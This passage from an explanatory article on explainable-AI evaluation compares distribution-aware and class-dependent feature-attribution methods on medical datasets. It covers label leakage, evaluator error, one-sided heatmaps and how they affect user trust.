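They kept the top-ranked features, at 13 levels from 0% to 100% of all features, and gave them to an evaluator trained on randomly masked inputs, as in EVAL-X. The score is the area under the curve of the true label's average log probability, so values closer to zero are better. On complete inputs, the evaluators separated the classes about as well as the original models.

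On all three datasets, many of the class-dependent methods scored better on part of the input than the evaluator did on all of it when they explained the true class. The distribution-aware SHAP-KL and FastSHAP-KL mostly stayed below the evaluator's full-input score, but FastSHAP-KL rose slightly above it on the retinal images, as did SHAP-KL on the discharge summaries. By the second lemma, no method could exceed the full-input score of a perfect evaluator, so the evaluator must have made errors. Jethani and colleagues argue that leakage was still the main cause of the class-dependent results because those methods exceeded the full-input score by more than SHAP-KL and FastSHAP-KL did.

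Puli and colleagues, who share an author with the 2023 paper, later wrote that partial retinal images beat complete ones because of evaluator error. A change in class proportions probably contributed. Healthy eyes made up 73.5% of the dataset, but the explanations were scored on a test set with equal numbers of each grade. An evaluator that had learned the original proportions would assign too low a probability to severe disease, and the lemma's bound wouldn't apply to its scores.

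The next table shows the results when the class-dependent methods explained the predicted class instead. SHAP-S is SHAP with a surrogate in place of a fixed fill-in, and FastSHAP is the one-pass version of SHAP-S.

| Method | ECGs | Retinal images | Discharge summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Distribution-aware** | | | |
| SHAP-KL | −0.073 | −1.596 | −0.618 |
| FastSHAP-KL | −0.075 | **−1.400** | −0.634 |
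| REAL-X | **−0.068** | −1.879 | – |
| **Class-dependent** | | | |
| SHAP-S | −0.095 | −1.623 | **−0.614** |
| FastSHAP | −0.088 | −1.851 | −0.627 |
| SHAP | −0.097 | −1.598 | −0.615 |
| LIME | −0.095 | −1.594 | **−0.614** |
| Grad-CAM | −0.069 | −1.988 | – |
| Integrated gradients | −0.128 | −1.443 | −0.635 |
| SmoothGrad | −0.130 | −1.718 | −0.634 |

The distribution-aware methods did better on average for ECGs and retinal images, and slightly worse for discharge summaries. But the differences within each group were often larger than those between the groups. Grad-CAM nearly matched the best method on ECGs even though it discards negative evidence. On the retinal images, giving each of the five grades a probability of 20% would score −1.61, which is better than half of the methods did.

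The fairest comparison is between SHAP-KL and SHAP-S, which both use a surrogate and differ only in what they explain. SHAP-KL was clearly better on ECGs, while the confidence intervals overlapped on the other two datasets. The gap was larger on CIFAR-10, where SHAP-KL scored −1.008 and SHAP-S scored −1.461. The test itself favours distribution-aware methods. Jethani and colleagues prove that, without access to the true labels, the best-scoring ranking is the one that minimises the average divergence from the full prediction over all levels.

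### When one class is the right question

Jethani and colleagues say a class-dependent explanation is useful when a chemist wants to know which parts of a molecule make it likely to stop a bacterium from growing, because the question concerns the same class for every molecule. Similarly, if a photograph contains a cat and a dog, someone who asks about "cat" wants the explanation to highlight the cat. *Unifying VXAI* lists a metric that gives explanations a higher score when they differ between classes.

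Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025) found in *CASE* that many widely used heatmap methods gave nearly identical maps whichever class they were used to explain. Such maps can't leak much about the chosen class, but they also can't show which features support it. Their method isolates the features that distinguish the predicted class from others, which makes the map more specific but shows less of the evidence against the prediction.

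Researchers still commonly explain one class at a time. *Shapley in Context* (2026) does this by default for classifiers of financial text, but notes that subtracting two classes' Shapley values explains the difference between them. *Contrastive Concept Importance* (2026) recommends this kind of comparison for close predictions and misclassifications, where people want to know why the model chose one class over another. Negative scores then mark evidence for the other class, but showing only the top scores would hide them here too.

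With SHAP and LIME, the problem is often how the scores are displayed. Showing all three scores for the flu patient, with their signs, would reveal that the negative test was the strongest single piece of evidence. Showing the full prediction of 60% next to the top two findings would correct the impression of confidence but wouldn't explain where the doubt came from. With Grad-CAM, the problem is in the method itself, because the standard map omits negative values. Jethani and colleagues suggest that users of class-dependent methods look at the explanations for every class, but acknowledge that this may be too much to ask.

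A test is flawed if it gives the explanation method the true label or counts extra confidence as success. Sufficiency counts extra confidence as success because lower scores are better. The fever and the cough score $60-86=-26$ points, which is better than the 0 that a perfect reproduction of the prediction would score. *EXP-CAM* (2025) reports a photograph of a charger that a classifier mistook for a radio with 28% confidence. Keeping only the region selected by the explanation raised the confidence to 91%, which the paper presents as a strength. Under SHAP-KL, this would be a large error. *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* (2025) points out a related weakness in earlier work on contrastive explanations, all of whose results used class probability to measure quality.

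It is less clear how much one-sided explanations mislead people. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) reports user studies on three datasets in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation, whether or not it was correct. This fits the concern about false confidence, but that result compares people who saw an explanation with people who saw none. A direct test would show some people only the supporting features and others the evidence on both sides.
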